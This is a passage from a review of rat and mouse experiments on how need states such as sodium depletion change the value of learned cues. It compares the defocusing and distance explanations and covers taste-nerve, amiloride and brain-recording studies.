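Dayan and Berridge place the problem earlier, in the representation of the outcome. Long training may blur this representation, a process they call *defocusing*. If it does, an aversion to one particular food will not affect the blurred representation, much as the walker who was full of fried fish still felt drawn by a smell of fish he did not recognize.

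Dayan and Berridge distinguish several degrees of blurring. A representation could be precise enough to identify one food, broad enough to cover all tasty foods, or so vague that it indicates only something good. The vaguest kind would be hard to distinguish from a cached value, but they argue that the two would still differ, because information learned elsewhere could affect the representation. Someone attracted by the smell of unidentified street food in London might lose interest after reading that street food there is unhygienic. A cached value attached to the smell would not change until the person had eaten the food and regretted it.

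They propose defocusing mainly to explain why extensively trained animals do not adjust, especially when experimenters create an aversion by making the animal ill. They suspect that changes in bodily need avoid this problem more often because such changes may act more directly on the brain's valuation systems. They also consider Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 alternative explanation for incentive learning. The animal may be able to work out the outcome's new value but be unsure of it, and so rely on a cached value until tasting the outcome makes it more certain.

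That third explanation does not easily account for the experiments on thirst. Having plenty of water is a rat's most ordinary state, so the rats would have to be uncertain about the combination of that state and that drink. The salt-lever rats faced an entirely new need, yet they adjusted at once. Dayan and Berridge suggest that rats may be more certain about what a cue predicts than about what an action will produce, which could explain the difference.

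### Testing the explanations against the results

Byrnes's explanation fits the experiments with short training better than defocusing does. It directly accounts for the difference between lever and flap, and for the effect of removing the flap. Defocusing could explain the difference only if the lever evoked a vaguer version of the pellet than the flap did. That is possible, but Dayan and Berridge link the blurring to long training, and the rats had learned both actions over the same period.

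The experiments in which rats ate their fill are a particular problem for defocusing. Being full makes almost all food less attractive, so even if the lever evoked only the general idea of food and not the taste of the pellets, the rats should have pressed less. Yet they kept pressing until they had eaten the pellets while full.

The change from hunger to thirst is less decisive. Because the rats were hungry during training, they might have remembered sugar water chiefly as something tasty and filling, and forgotten that it was a drink. Thirst would then not make them prefer it to pellets. But they would have had to forget a very basic property of the outcome after only moderate training. The rats that learned to earn two different solutions could still tell which action earned which, even though both were drinks.

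Shipley and Colwill (1996) first found the immediate adjustment with weaker sugar water, and Dickinson and Balleine then reproduced it. This result also counts against a simple version of defocusing. If the rats mistook the weak solution for plain water, this confusion made them more responsive to thirst.

Blurring should therefore hinder revaluation only when a change affects one outcome and spares others in the same category, as an aversion to a particular flavour does. Thirst affects the value of drinks in general, so it should be especially effective at revaluing an outcome that the rat remembers only as "a drink".

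In Byrnes's terms, the weak solution probably worked through the first route, since the learned value of water when thirsty extended to something that tasted similar. His explanation does not predict how similar the taste must be. It could also become circular if researchers treat every immediate adjustment as evidence of an overlooked earlier experience. They could reduce this risk by testing separately which concentrations of sugar solution rats confuse with water, then checking whether rats start to need incentive learning at the concentration where they can tell the two apart.

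Experiments with long training support defocusing more strongly. Adams (1982) showed early on that after enough practice, rats keep working for an outcome that has lost its value. Distance alone cannot explain this, because the lever is no further from the food after a thousand presses than after a hundred. Byrnes therefore adds a separate process, in which the rat no longer thinks of the food. The same process produces the habitual walk to the candy shelf.

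Experiments in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* complicate that explanation. Hungry rats learned to press for pellets, and the experimenters later tested them when they were full. After moderate training, tasting the pellets while full reduced pressing. After much longer training, it had no reliable effect in the first two experiments, but pressing fell in a final experiment that gave the rats more opportunity to taste the pellets while full.

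Tasting more pellets changed how often the rats pressed the well-practised lever, so they must still have connected the lever with its outcome in some way. The lever could have evoked a vague memory of food whose value fell gradually as the rats tasted the pellets, as Dayan and Berridge's idea would allow. It could equally have evoked a precise but weak memory, which affected pressing only when the pellets had become unattractive enough.

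The same difficulty applies to a vague memory of food. The rats had often eaten ordinary food until they were full, so a lever that reminded them of food in general should have lost its appeal even without extra pellets. For defocusing to explain the result, long training would have to leave something closer to a general expectation of reward, which would look much like the cached value that defocusing was meant to replace.

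Dayan and Berridge also apply defocusing to an older maze experiment. Thistlethwaite (1952) gave thirsty rats extensive practice at finding water in a maze that also contained food. When the rats became hungry, they kept going to the water and ignored the food's location until they had eaten there while hungry. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that the practice had narrowed their mental map of the maze. A narrowed map differs from a blurred memory of the water, because the rats needed to think of the food instead, and an adequate memory of an outcome does not help an animal that never considers that outcome as an option.

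Animals adjust less to cues that they learned about only through another cue. This fits Byrnes's proposal, because such a cue is a step further from the outcome, but it fits the usual explanation, a direct response that bypasses the outcome, equally well. Defocusing could produce the same result if memories became vaguer with each step, but Dayan and Berridge do not commit to this, and they leave open whether the brain's quickest form of revaluation can work across several steps.

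The result hardest to reconcile with defocusing comes from experiments in which a cue makes animals work harder for the particular food it predicts. A cue for pellets, for example, increases pressing on a lever that earned pellets more than on one that earned sugar water. Holland (2004) found that after extended training, the cue kept this effect even when the food had lost its value. The rats went to the food dish less often when the cue appeared, so they had registered the change.

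Dayan and Berridge suggest that the rats held several representations at once, and that the one guiding their effort had lost detail. But a cue cannot make rats favour the pellet lever over the sugar-water lever unless it carries enough information to distinguish the two foods. If that information was available, it is unclear why the loss of detail should have hidden the change in value. A more natural reading is that the cue reminded the rats of the right food, and that this memory prompted the matching action without evoking the food's new value.

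Hauber, Münster and colleagues note that researchers have studied this insensitivity relatively little. It is still one of the clearest behavioural cases of a feature that is encoded and linked but seems not to be readable, since the animals' choice of action shows that they have the information.

### Experiments that would separate the two explanations

Experimenters can separately vary how far an action is from its outcome and whether a change in value affects one food or a whole category. The explanations make different predictions about these two factors. In Byrnes's theory, neither kind of change should affect a distant action until the animal tastes the outcome again, even if the animal remembers the outcome in detail. Both kinds should affect an action next to the outcome. In Dayan and Berridge's theory, a vague memory of the outcome should keep an aversion to one flavour from affecting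 the action, but a change that makes every food less attractive should still affect it. Distance should matter only if it makes the memory vaguer.

After short training, the existing results match Byrnes's prediction. Rats adjusted the second action in a sequence but not the first, both when they were full and when the sugar had made them ill. There appear to be no comparable results for rats with very long training, where defocusing ought to be strongest. An experiment to test this would teach rats the same sequence for either a few days or several weeks. Some rats would then learn an aversion to the particular food and others would eat their fill, and the experimenters would test both groups before letting them taste the food again.

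The experiment would also need an independent check of what the rats remember, which a cue for a particular food could provide. If the cue still increased only the action that had earned that food, the memory behind that choice could not be badly blurred. Dayan and Berridge propose a related test that would vary hunger and thirst and offer rewards from several categories. If a cue increased effort for other foods but not for drinks or drugs, this would be evidence that the rats remembered the category of the reward but not the specific food. A purely general value would instead increase effort for all of them.

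## Experiments in which the needed nutrient cannot be sensed

When Dickinson and Balleine's rats failed to adjust, it was hard to tell whether the lever no longer evoked the drink in any detail or the evaluator could not use what the lever evoked. Experimenters can avoid this problem by removing one feature and watching what happens to the want. Sodium suits this approach because rats and mice recognize it mainly through one kind of channel in their taste cells, which a drug can block. Other nutrients, such as the vitamin thiamine, seem to have no taste that a rat recognizes, so a shortage of them shows how an animal behaves when the feature was never there.

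### What the sodium appetite responds to

A shortage of sodium makes rats want the taste of sodium. This usually gets them the sodium itself, but experimenters can separate the two. Handal's depleted rats took to sodium salts before their bodies could have benefited. Rowland (2023), in *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*, describes several other experiments that support the same conclusion. Rodgers fed rats a sodium-deficient diet for several weeks and then offered them food that contained sodium. The rats briefly preferred this food, but only if they could taste the salt. Bertino and Tordoff depleted rats faster, with furosemide, and let them choose between unsalted food and the same food with up to 8% salt. In the first two hours the depleted rats strongly preferred the salted food even at 8%, while rats with enough sodium avoided it.

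Taste also helps end the appetite. Wolf, Schulkin and Simson gave depleted rats enough sodium to replace their losses, either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. In a later test, rats given the sodium by mouth drank about 2 ml of a salt solution, and rats given none drank about 5 ml. Rats dosed through the tube drank about 3 ml in tests up to four hours afterwards, and the untasted sodium took about 16 hours to work nearly as well as the tasted sodium. The untasted sodium did reduce drinking from the start, so the appetite must also depend on signals from inside the body, but these seem weaker or slower. *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* likewise reports that detecting sodium in the mouth rapidly quenches the appetite.

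Morrison and Young's *Taste control over sodium intake in sodium deficient rats* most clearly separates the taste of a solution from its sodium content. To normal rats, a certain sodium chloride solution tastes very similar to a sodium carbonate solution with a fifth as much sodium. Morrison and Young used formalin to make rats sodium deficient, and these rats drank equal amounts of the two solutions. Rats that could track how much sodium they were getting should have drunk far more of the carbonate.

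Rats also tend to overshoot, typically taking in two to three times as much sodium as they lost in an abrupt depletion, according to *Matching salt intake to physiological need in rats using foraging protocols*. Their reliance on taste may not fully explain this, because Rowland notes that the excess disappears under some conditions. Rats that have to press a lever more and more times for each drink take in roughly half as much as rats that drink freely, and rats do not overshoot on very dilute salt water either.

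Sodium-depleted rats will work for the taste of salt. Spector describes an experiment in which Quartermain, Miller and Wolf (1967) taught rats to press a bar for water, depleted them of sodium, and then let the bar deliver a salt solution. Within ten minutes the rats were pressing at very high rates, long before they had drunk enough to replace much of the missing sodium. The more depleted they were, the more they pressed. Depleted rats that still received water pressed very little.

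Lithium is an exception to the rule that sodium-depleted rats want only sodium. Spector cites Nachman (1962) as part of the evidence that rats barely distinguish the two by taste. A depleted rat may therefore be eager to drink lithium chloride, which contains no sodium and makes rats ill.

Neural recordings suggest why this happens. *Anion size modulates salt taste in rats* (Breza and Contreras, 2011) describes a group of neurons that carry taste signals from the front of the tongue and respond to sodium and lithium salts, but hardly at all to other salts or other tastes. If the evaluator relies on these neurons, it receives much the same signal from sodium and lithium. This signal normally works well as a proxy for sodium because animals rarely come across much lithium.

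A more accurate memory of the outcome would not correct the error, because even a perfect memory of how lithium chloride tasted would include the taste that makes sodium attractive. The rat could learn from its illness that this taste is dangerous, but it would then probably avoid sodium too.

In some species the signal may also be a smell. *The olfactory detection of sodium and lithium salts by sodium deficient cattle* (1983) reports that as cattle run short of sodium, they become better at smelling very low concentrations of salt and start to move around more in search of it.

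### Blocking the sodium channel

In *The cells and peripheral representation of sodium taste in mice*, Chandrashekar, Kuhn and colleagues (2010) peeled the surface layer from mouse tongues and recorded from individual taste cells while washing salt solutions over the layer. Some cells responded to weak sodium chloride but not to potassium chloride, and the drug amiloride stopped this response. Other cells responded only to strong solutions of either salt, and amiloride did not affect them. Taruno and Gordon connect this division to behaviour in a review of salt taste, writing that sodium-dependent pathways attract animals to salt and sodium-independent ones repel them.

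Amiloride blocks the epithelial sodium channel (ENaC), which lets sodium into cells. Rats cannot taste the drug, so experimenters can mix it into a drink to remove the sodium-specific signal without adding a new flavour.

*Amiloride-sensitive sodium signals and salt appetite* (1999) measured how much this changes what rats drink. The rats had a sodium appetite, and the fluid they swallowed drained out of the stomach ("sham drinking"), so their intake depended mostly on taste. The experimenters also tested rats after cutting the chorda tympani, a nerve that carries taste signals from the front of the tongue.

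| Rats | Solution | Average intake |
|---|---|---|
| No surgery to the nerve | Sodium chloride | 41.9 ml |
| No surgery to the nerve | Sodium chloride with amiloride | 6.9 ml |
| No surgery to the nerve | Potassium chloride | 8.8 ml |
| Sham surgery | Sodium chloride | 35.8 ml |
| Chorda tympani cut | Sodium chloride | 8.7 ml |
| Chorda tympani cut | Sodium chloride with amiloride | 0.5 ml |

Amiloride reduced the rats' intake of sodium chloride by more than 80%, to about the same level as their intake of potassium chloride. The solution still contained the same amount of sodium, and the rats still needed it.

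Chandrashekar and colleagues removed the signal in another way, by breeding mice whose taste cells lacked working ENaC. In these mice the chorda tympani did not respond to weak sodium chloride but responded normally to potassium chloride and to sweet, sour, bitter and savoury tastes. The researchers then depleted the mice of sodium with furosemide and a low-sodium diet. Their normal littermates licked salt solutions avidly, while the mice without working ENaC showed little or no preference for salt over water.

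When thirsty, the mice without the channel avoided strong solutions of sodium chloride and potassium chloride as much as their littermates did. So they could still taste strong salt water, but only through the pathway that makes it unpleasant and responds to many salts. Such a mouse could presumably learn that a lever predicts something harsh and salty. This would not help it when it ran short of sodium, because potassium chloride would taste harsh and salty too. An animal can therefore distinguish an outcome from many others but still lack the distinction it needs, in this case between sodium and other salts.

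Each method also makes up for a weakness in the other. The mutant mice had lacked the signal ever since their taste cells matured, so their indifference might have come from a lifetime without the taste of sodium. But the rats had tasted sodium normally until they drank amiloride, and they lost interest too. Conversely, a drug can have side effects in the mouth that deleting a gene does not.

It is less certain that people depend on the same channel. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that amiloride altered the taste of salt in some human studies but had no significant effect in several others.

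### Cutting the taste nerves

*Salt taste discrimination after bilateral section of the chorda tympani or glossopharyngeal nerves* found that cutting the chorda tympani, which serves only about 15% of a rat's taste buds, severely impaired rats' ability to tell sodium chloride from potassium chloride. The rats could still tell sugar from bitter quinine. Cutting the glossopharyngeal nerve, which comes from the back of the tongue and serves about four times as many taste buds, did not affect how well rats distinguished the two salts. The loss therefore depends on which signal is missing rather than on how much of the sense of taste remains.

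Cutting the nerve also made the appetite of depleted rats less specific to sodium in experiments by Breslin, Spector and Grill (1993, 1995), cited in *Chorda Tympani Transection and Selective Desalivation Differentially Disrupt Two-Lever Salt Discrimination Performance* (St. John, Markison and colleagues, 1997). In one test of this kind, experimenters offered rats four chloride salts, each at two concentrations, for ten seconds at a time. Eight depleted rats with the nerve intact licked both sodium solutions substantially more than any other salt. Eight with the nerve cut licked sodium chloride less than the intact rats did, and licked weak potassium chloride about as much as sodium chloride.

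Markison and colleagues (1995) cut the nerve from the back of the tongue and found that the appetite stayed specific to sodium (*Glossopharyngeal Nerve Transection Does Not Compromise the Specificity of Taste-Guided Sodium Appetite*). This matches the result for telling the salts apart and makes a general effect of surgery or of losing taste buds an unlikely explanation.

Rats keep some interest in sodium after losing the chorda tympani. In the table, rats with the nerve cut drank 8.7 ml of sodium chloride, but almost nothing once the experimenters added amiloride, so some of the sodium-specific signal must have been reaching the brain by another route. Sollars (1998) found a likely candidate in a nerve from the roof of the mouth, which responds strongly to sodium chloride and much less when amiloride is present.

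The chorda tympani also controls two pairs of salivary glands, so cutting it might have affected taste by changing the saliva. St. John and colleagues tested this with three groups of five rats that had learned to press one lever after tasting sodium chloride and another after tasting potassium chloride. Before surgery, each group chose correctly 90% of the time. Removing the glands lowered this to 80%, while cutting the nerve lowered it to 67.7%. The change in saliva explains only part of the effect. Performance returns to normal when the nerve grows back, which suggests the rats had not forgotten what they learned about the levers.

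### Losing a want and wanting the wrong salt

An animal that can no longer identify what it needs might stop wanting it, or might start wanting something similar instead. Amiloride mostly has the first effect. Rats given the drug treated sodium chloride like some other salt, rather than treating every salt like sodium.

Spector, Guagliardo and St. John (1996), in *Amiloride Disrupts NaCl versus KCl Discrimination Performance*, tested this with five thirsty rats and the same kind of two-lever task. A correct choice earned water and an incorrect one earned a 30-second wait. Without amiloride the rats chose correctly about 90% of the time. At the highest dose they pressed the potassium lever about 75% of the time after tasting potassium and about 71% of the time after tasting sodium, so they were correct on only about 29% of the sodium trials.

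To test whether amiloride had simply made the sodium chloride tasteless, Spector and colleagues ran a final session in which they replaced the sodium solutions with water. The rats chose between the levers roughly at random after tasting water, but they chose the potassium lever much more often after tasting sodium chloride with amiloride. The drug had therefore made sodium chloride taste like the potassium salt rather than like water.

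The confusion nevertheless weakened the sodium appetite without redirecting it, because potassium chloride has no special value to a rat that lacks sodium. Lithium chloride, by contrast, produces the signal that rats use to recognize sodium, so it acquires sodium's value when they are depleted. An animal therefore pursues the wrong thing when it mistakes something useless or harmful for the needed outcome, but loses the want when it mistakes the needed outcome for something to which its evaluator gives no special value.

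The nerve-cut experiments are harder to classify. Depleted rats with a cut chorda tympani licked weak potassium chloride about as much as sodium chloride. Their sodium licking fell, which could by itself have brought the two rates closer together, so at least part of the effect was a loss of appetite. The appetite may also have spread to potassium. To show that, experimenters would need to find that the cut made depleted rats lick potassium more than intact depleted rats do, and that it did not do so in rats with plenty of sodium.

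### Needs without a recognizable taste

Rodgers and Rozin (1966) offered rats deficient in thiamine (vitamin B1) a choice between their familiar food and an unfamiliar one. The rats immediately preferred the unfamiliar food, even when the familiar one contained the thiamine. Deficient rats often end up eating a diet that contains thiamine, and researchers once took this as evidence of an innate hunger for the vitamin, comparable to the appetite for sodium.

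Rozin (1967) found that deficient rats were attracted to new food partly because they had developed an aversion to the old diet. They treated the old diet much as healthy rats treat food laced with quinine, for example by spilling it from the dish, and they kept avoiding it after they recovered. New food attracted them largely because it was different from the food that had made them ill.

Rozin and Kalat (1971) argued that rats deal with most dietary deficiencies through the same kind of learning that helps them avoid poison. A rat can associate a flavour with illness that begins hours later, and it can also come to prefer a flavour that preceded recovery. When it settles on a food that contains thiamine, it has usually learned about that food's flavour and after-effects, and it need not have recognized anything common to all foods with thiamine.

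Novelty is thus a rough proxy for thiamine. If the usual diet lacks the vitamin, almost any other food is more likely to contain it, but an unfamiliar food can lack it too. The rat finds out whether a food helps only by eating it and feeling the effects afterwards, which is retraining in the sense used here. Sodium-depleted rats do not need this trial and error, because they can identify the right food by taste from the first mouthful.

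The difference should also appear with learned cues. Suppose a well-fed rat is trained with two levers, one that predicts food with thiamine and one that predicts the same food without it. If the rat cannot tell the foods apart, its learned model cannot represent the difference in what the levers predict. Making the rat deficient in thiamine could not then lead it to choose the thiamine lever, even if its body registered the deficiency accurately. The rat might avoid both levers if it had eaten similar food while becoming ill.

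Protein seems to pose a similar problem. In *Use of social information by sodium- and protein-deficient rats*, Galef and Whiskin (2008) contrast sodium, which rats identify easily, with protein, which they do not. They address Boyd and Richerson's prediction that animals should rely more on what others eat when they have difficulty learning to find a nutrient themselves. Another rat's choice of food would then serve as one more proxy for the nutrient.

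A deficiency can also change an animal's tastes in ways not obviously related to what it lacks. Stewart and Bhagavan (1982), in *Sodium and Potassium Chloride Preferences in Pyridoxine-Deficient Rats*, raised rats from weaning on a diet without vitamin B6. After 30 days, their preference for potassium chloride was 80.1%, compared with 32.4% in rats on a normal diet. Their preference for sodium chloride was not significantly higher, but the normal rats' preference was already high, which left little room for an increase. Potassium chloride contains no vitamin B6, so drinking it would not cure the deficiency. Calling it a proxy for the vitamin would require evidence that potassium and B6 tend to occur together in food. The deficiency may simply have changed how potassium chloride tasted.

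The evidence about calcium is more mixed. In *Parabrachial lesions in rats disrupt sodium appetite*, Norgren and colleagues studied rats on a calcium-deficient diet. Some of the rats had damage to the parabrachial nuclei, which relay taste signals in the brainstem. Neither the damaged rats nor the undamaged controls developed an appetite for calcium chloride, but both groups started to drink a strong solution of sodium chloride, which contains no calcium.

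Brain damage that disrupts the appetite for sodium chloride produced by furosemide left the appetite for it produced by calcium deficiency intact. The two appetites therefore seem to rely on partly different pathways, which suggests that these rats had not mistaken a lack of calcium for a lack of sodium. Salty foods in the wild may often contain calcium, in which case saltiness would be a proxy for calcium in the strict sense, but the experiment did not test this.

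Other experiments suggest that animals can find calcium itself. Animals lose calcium after surgeons remove their parathyroid glands, which help maintain blood calcium. According to VIVO Pathophysiology's *Taste Preferences*, these animals choose water with calcium chloride over both plain water and water with an equivalent amount of sodium chloride. Norgren and colleagues note that young rats on a calcium-deficient diet can develop an appetite for calcium chloride, although their own rats did not. Coldwell and Tordoff successfully used calcium in place of sodium, which also suggests that rats can store something specific to calcium.

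Researchers disagree about whether the appetite for calcium depends on a dedicated taste. Tordoff and colleagues have argued that it does, and have linked the taste of calcium to T1R3, a protein that also forms part of the receptors for sweet and savoury tastes. A preference for calcium chloride does not show which view is right if the animals have had time to feel better after drinking it, because they could have learned to like whatever flavour came before the improvement. Experimenters could test this better with Handal's method, by giving calcium-deficient rats their first taste of several salts and counting how often they lick in the first few seconds. Handal's own rats were indifferent to calcium chloride, but they lacked sodium, so this does not show how calcium-deficient rats would respond.

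Until someone settles the question, calcium is a poor example of either a sensed or an unsensed nutrient. The rats that drank sodium chloride still show that a real need state can change what an animal wants the first time it experiences the shortage, without directing the animal to what it needs.

### Removing the signal while an animal learns a cue

Most of these experiments measured how animals responded to a solution already in the mouth, so they show which signal the evaluator uses when an animal tastes salt. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the salt lever attracted rats before they tasted anything, so the evaluator must have responded to a prediction. Adding amiloride to a drink cannot show whether that prediction stands in for the same sodium-specific signal, though this is a natural assumption.

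In the two-salt task, rats pressed levers after tasting a solution, and thirst motivated them throughout. The task shows that a rat can use the sodium signal to decide what to do, but not that it can recall the signal when something else reminds it of sodium.

Krieckhaus and Wolf's experiment comes closer, since their rats learned about the lever before they ran short of sodium. But the rats that pressed less had earned drinks without sodium, so the experiment could not separate the taste of sodium from its other possible effects on the rats, such as how they felt afterwards.

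A better test would give rats real sodium but prevent them from recognizing it during training only. There may be no published experiment that does this and then tests whether a change in need alters the value of the cue. The closest is an experiment by Hill and colleagues (1990), which Spector and colleagues describe. Rats learned an aversion to sodium chloride while tasting it under amiloride. They later avoided sodium-free salts too, which rats do not usually do after learning to avoid sodium chloride.

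In that experiment, the missing signal affected what the rats learned as well as how they responded at the time. They appear to have remembered the taste as they experienced it, similar to other salts, and formed the aversion to that remembered taste. This supports the idea that a later change in value can act only on features the animal encoded during learning. However, the illness changed the taste's value directly, so the result does not show what a need state would do.

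A sodium version could reuse Robinson and Berridge's procedure. One group of rats would learn that a lever predicts salt water, a second that it predicts salt water containing amiloride, and a third that it predicts potassium chloride solution. The experimenters would then deplete all the rats of sodium and show them the lever with no fluid. If rats approach the lever only when it evokes the sodium-specific taste, only the first group should approach it.

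The experimenters would need to use weaker salt water than Robinson and Berridge did, or first check that amiloride still made a very strong solution taste like potassium chloride. Robinson and Berridge's solution was more than seven times as concentrated as the strongest one in the two-lever task. Spector and colleagues found that disrupting the rats' choices took nearly four times as much amiloride at their highest concentration of sodium chloride as at their lowest.

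If the amiloride group approached the lever anyway, the rats must have learned about the sodium without relying on its usual taste, perhaps by detecting it after swallowing. The experimenters could test that possibility by letting the fluid drain from the stomach during training, as in the sham-drinking experiments.

Experimenters could also reverse the order, training rats normally and applying amiloride to the mouth only for the test. The drug should not stop these rats from approaching the lever, because they would be responding to a memory of the taste. It should affect them only when the salt water arrived, which they should find much less pleasant than they expected.

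## Recordings and lesions: outcome identity and value in the brain

If the salt lever attracts a sodium-depleted rat by bringing saltiness to mind, some part of the rat's brain should respond to what a cue predicts, whether or not the outcome is worth having. Some part must also combine that prediction with signals that the body is short of sodium, or the lever's value could not change. Researchers have looked for both by recording from neurons, staining brain tissue for signs of recent activity, and destroying or silencing particular regions. Recording and staining can identify neurons that are active when a rat wants salt, but the rat might want it just as much without them. Destroying or silencing a region tests whether the rat needs that region to want salt, although it may be necessary only because it passes a signal on.

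### Predicting which food is coming

Rats usually learn little about a new cue if they already expect the food that follows it. McDannald, Lucantonio and colleagues used this effect in *Ventral Striatum and Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Both Required for Model-Based, but Not Model-Free, Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They taught rats that certain lights predicted certain foods, then added a new sound to each light. The rats learned about the sound if the amount of food increased, and also if only the kind of food changed, even though they valued the new food about as much as the old one. If they had stored only a cached value for the light, the change in the kind of food would not have surprised them.

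Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes, still learned when the amount of food increased, but not when only its kind changed. A preference for the new food therefore doesn't explain why healthy rats learned from the change of food. If it did, the damaged rats should have learned too, since they could still learn from a better reward. Damage to the ventral striatum, a deeper region that includes the nucleus accumbens, impaired both kinds of learning.

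The orbitofrontal cortex also seems to matter when an animal has to act on such a prediction. Gallagher, McMahan and Schoenbaum (1999) damaged it in rats, taught them that a light predicted food, and then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. The rats learned to refuse the food but still responded to the light just as much, while healthy rats responded less. So the damaged rats knew that the light meant food and that the food was now bad, but did not combine the two.

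Takahashi and colleagues (2017) found that dopamine neurons respond to more than value. These neurons, which are in the midbrain and release the chemical messenger dopamine into the nucleus accumbens and elsewhere, responded when rats expecting chocolate milk got vanilla milk, or the reverse, although the rats liked both equally. Dopamine had long been thought to carry information only about value, and in the standard theory a burst of it means that things have turned out better than expected.

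Fry, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Devaluing memories of reward*, tested whether dopamine neurons are needed to change the value of a remembered taste. They taught mice that a sound predicted sugar water. They then played the sound alone and made the mice ill with lithium chloride, so the mice never had the sugar and the illness together. The mice later drank less sugar water, and their licking pattern suggested that they found it less pleasant. The sound had apparently evoked the taste vividly enough for the mice to associate the remembered taste with the illness.

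Silencing dopamine neurons while the sound was paired with illness prevented this change, so the neurons were needed for it. The result doesn't show what they contributed. They might help the sound evoke the taste, or help the mouse connect the taste, once evoked, with being ill.

The experiment also bears on defocusing, Dayan and Berridge's proposal that long training blurs the memory of an outcome. The sound could change the value of sugar in this way after 16 pairings with it, but had little effect after 64. But when Fry and colleagues stimulated the dopamine neurons of mice that had received 64 pairings, sugar did become less pleasant to them. The mice must still have had some memory of the taste, so long training may make a detailed memory harder to evoke rather than erase it.

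The sound did not become noticeably less attractive to the mice. They enjoyed the sugar less when they tasted it, but they started drinking about as often as before. This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the salt lever.

### A salt cue before and after depletion

*Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) reports the most direct recordings of responses to a salt cue. They were made in the rear part of the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. The rats had learned one cue for sugar and another for very salty water. While the rats had enough sodium, the neurons fired vigorously to the sugar cue but not to the salt cue. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time and presented the cues alone. The neurons now fired much more to the salt cue than before,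 although the rats had not yet tasted salt while depleted.

This is the neural counterpart of the rats' instant approach to the lever. The neurons responded to whichever cue the rats had reason to want, so they do not seem to represent saltiness. If they did, they should have responded to the salt cue on both days, because it predicted the same taste throughout.

*Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior* supports the same conclusion. Rats choosing between water and sugar water gradually switched from water to sugar water as their thirst wore off, and the activity of most of the recorded ventral pallidum neurons closely followed the switch. The ventral pallidum therefore probably takes part in the evaluation or receives its result, while some other region holds the prediction of what is coming.

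Robinson and Berridge measured activity in more of the brain using Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. They used 21 rats that had not taken part in the behavioural test, divided into four groups. Three groups were depleted of sodium. The first saw the salt lever but received no fluid, the second saw no lever, and the third tasted a 3% salt solution. The fourth group had enough sodium and served as the baseline.

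| Region | Increase when depleted only | Increase when depleted and tasting salt | Increase when depleted and seeing the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens, front half of the medial shell | None reported | Over 550% | 1,700% |
| Ventral pallidum, front half | None reported | Over 262% | Over 600% |
| Infralimbic cortex | Over 250% | Over 195% | Over 550% |
| Ventral tegmental area | None reported | None reported | Over 450% |

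The ventral tegmental area contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons, and the infralimbic cortex is part of the prefrontal cortex. In all four regions, the lever and the shortage together produced a larger increase than the shortage alone. The lever also produced a larger increase than the taste of salt, so these regions probably do not respond only to salt in the mouth.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, which describes experiments on how dopamine neurons respond to salt, supports one of these comparisons. The researchers found no change in Fos in the midbrain's dopamine regions after using furosemide to deplete rats of sodium. The shortage alone may therefore have little effect on these regions until the rat meets something to do with salt. But they caution that they could have missed an early response, because Fos levels peak and then fall.

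The size of the differences is less certain than the table suggests. Robinson and Berridge give the largest increase as 1,700% in their results but describe increases of up to tenfold in their discussion. Judging by the statistics, most of their comparisons between the lever and baseline groups involved about seven rats in total. They compared the groups with the baseline but report no direct test of whether the lever group differed from the group that was only depleted.

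A more serious problem is that no group of rats saw the salt lever while they had enough sodium. Robinson and Berridge attribute the high Fos levels to the combination of lever and need, but the lever might have raised Fos in some of these regions even without the need, since rats with enough sodium avoid the lever and avoidance also takes brain activity. The depleted rats were presumably sniffing and gnawing the lever, so some of the Fos could reflect their movements. And because Fos builds up slowly, it cannot show whether a region became active before the rats approached the lever or as a result.

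The Fos results also leave the role of the orbitofrontal cortex open. Fos there more than tripled in the rats that saw the lever, but the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.111). The region may be needed to revalue a cue after illness but matter less when the body is short of sodium. That would fit Dayan and Berridge's suspicion that bodily needs act more directly on valuation.

### Silencing the ventral pallidum

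Chang, Smedley and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking*, tested whether rats need the ventral pallidum to seek salt. They used optogenetics, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that experimenters can briefly switch them off. The rats first learned that one chamber contained salt and another sugar. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium and let them move freely between the chambers, now without salt or sugar.

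Depleted rats normally spend more time in the salt chamber than they did before. According to the summary in Neuronline, silencing the front and central ventral pallidum during the test reduced this increase. In a later test, when salt was available again, silencing the same areas had little effect on how much more of it the rats drank.

The ventral pallidum was working normally when the rats learned about the chambers, so silencing it cannot have stopped them from learning where the salt was. It also did not remove their appetite, since they still drank the salt. The silencing interfered with turning a remembered place and a present need into movement toward the salt. It may have disrupted the evaluation itself, or a later step, so that the rat's brain worked out that the salt chamber was valuable but could not make the rat go there.

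Silencing the rear part of the ventral pallidum had no effect on seeking or drinking, even though Tindell and colleagues had recorded the response to the salt cue there. The neurons there may receive a copy of a value worked out elsewhere, without being needed for the rat to act on it. Alternatively, they may be needed for responding to a brief cue but not to a place. The silencing light may also have reached too few neurons in the rear to have an effect.

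The Fos results fit the silencing experiment better than the recordings do. Robinson and Berridge report that Fos increased in the front half of the ventral pallidum in depleted rats that saw the lever, and in both halves in depleted rats that tasted salt. Together, the Fos and silencing results suggest that the front half is more important for wanting salt before it arrives, though the Fos experiment is too small to establish this alone.

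### Dopamine responses to salt and to its cue

Measurements of dopamine release do not support the idea that the salt cue makes a depleted rat approach by triggering a burst of dopamine, even though the increase of Fos in the ventral tegmental area suggests this explanation.

Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, measured brief bursts of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats. A strong salt solution in the mouth evoked dopamine in sodium-depleted rats but not in rats with enough sodium. This response did not require earlier experience of salt while depleted. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a similar change in the firing of dopamine neurons. Salt reduced their firing below its usual level in rats with enough sodium, but after depletion it produced larger peaks than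 sugar did.

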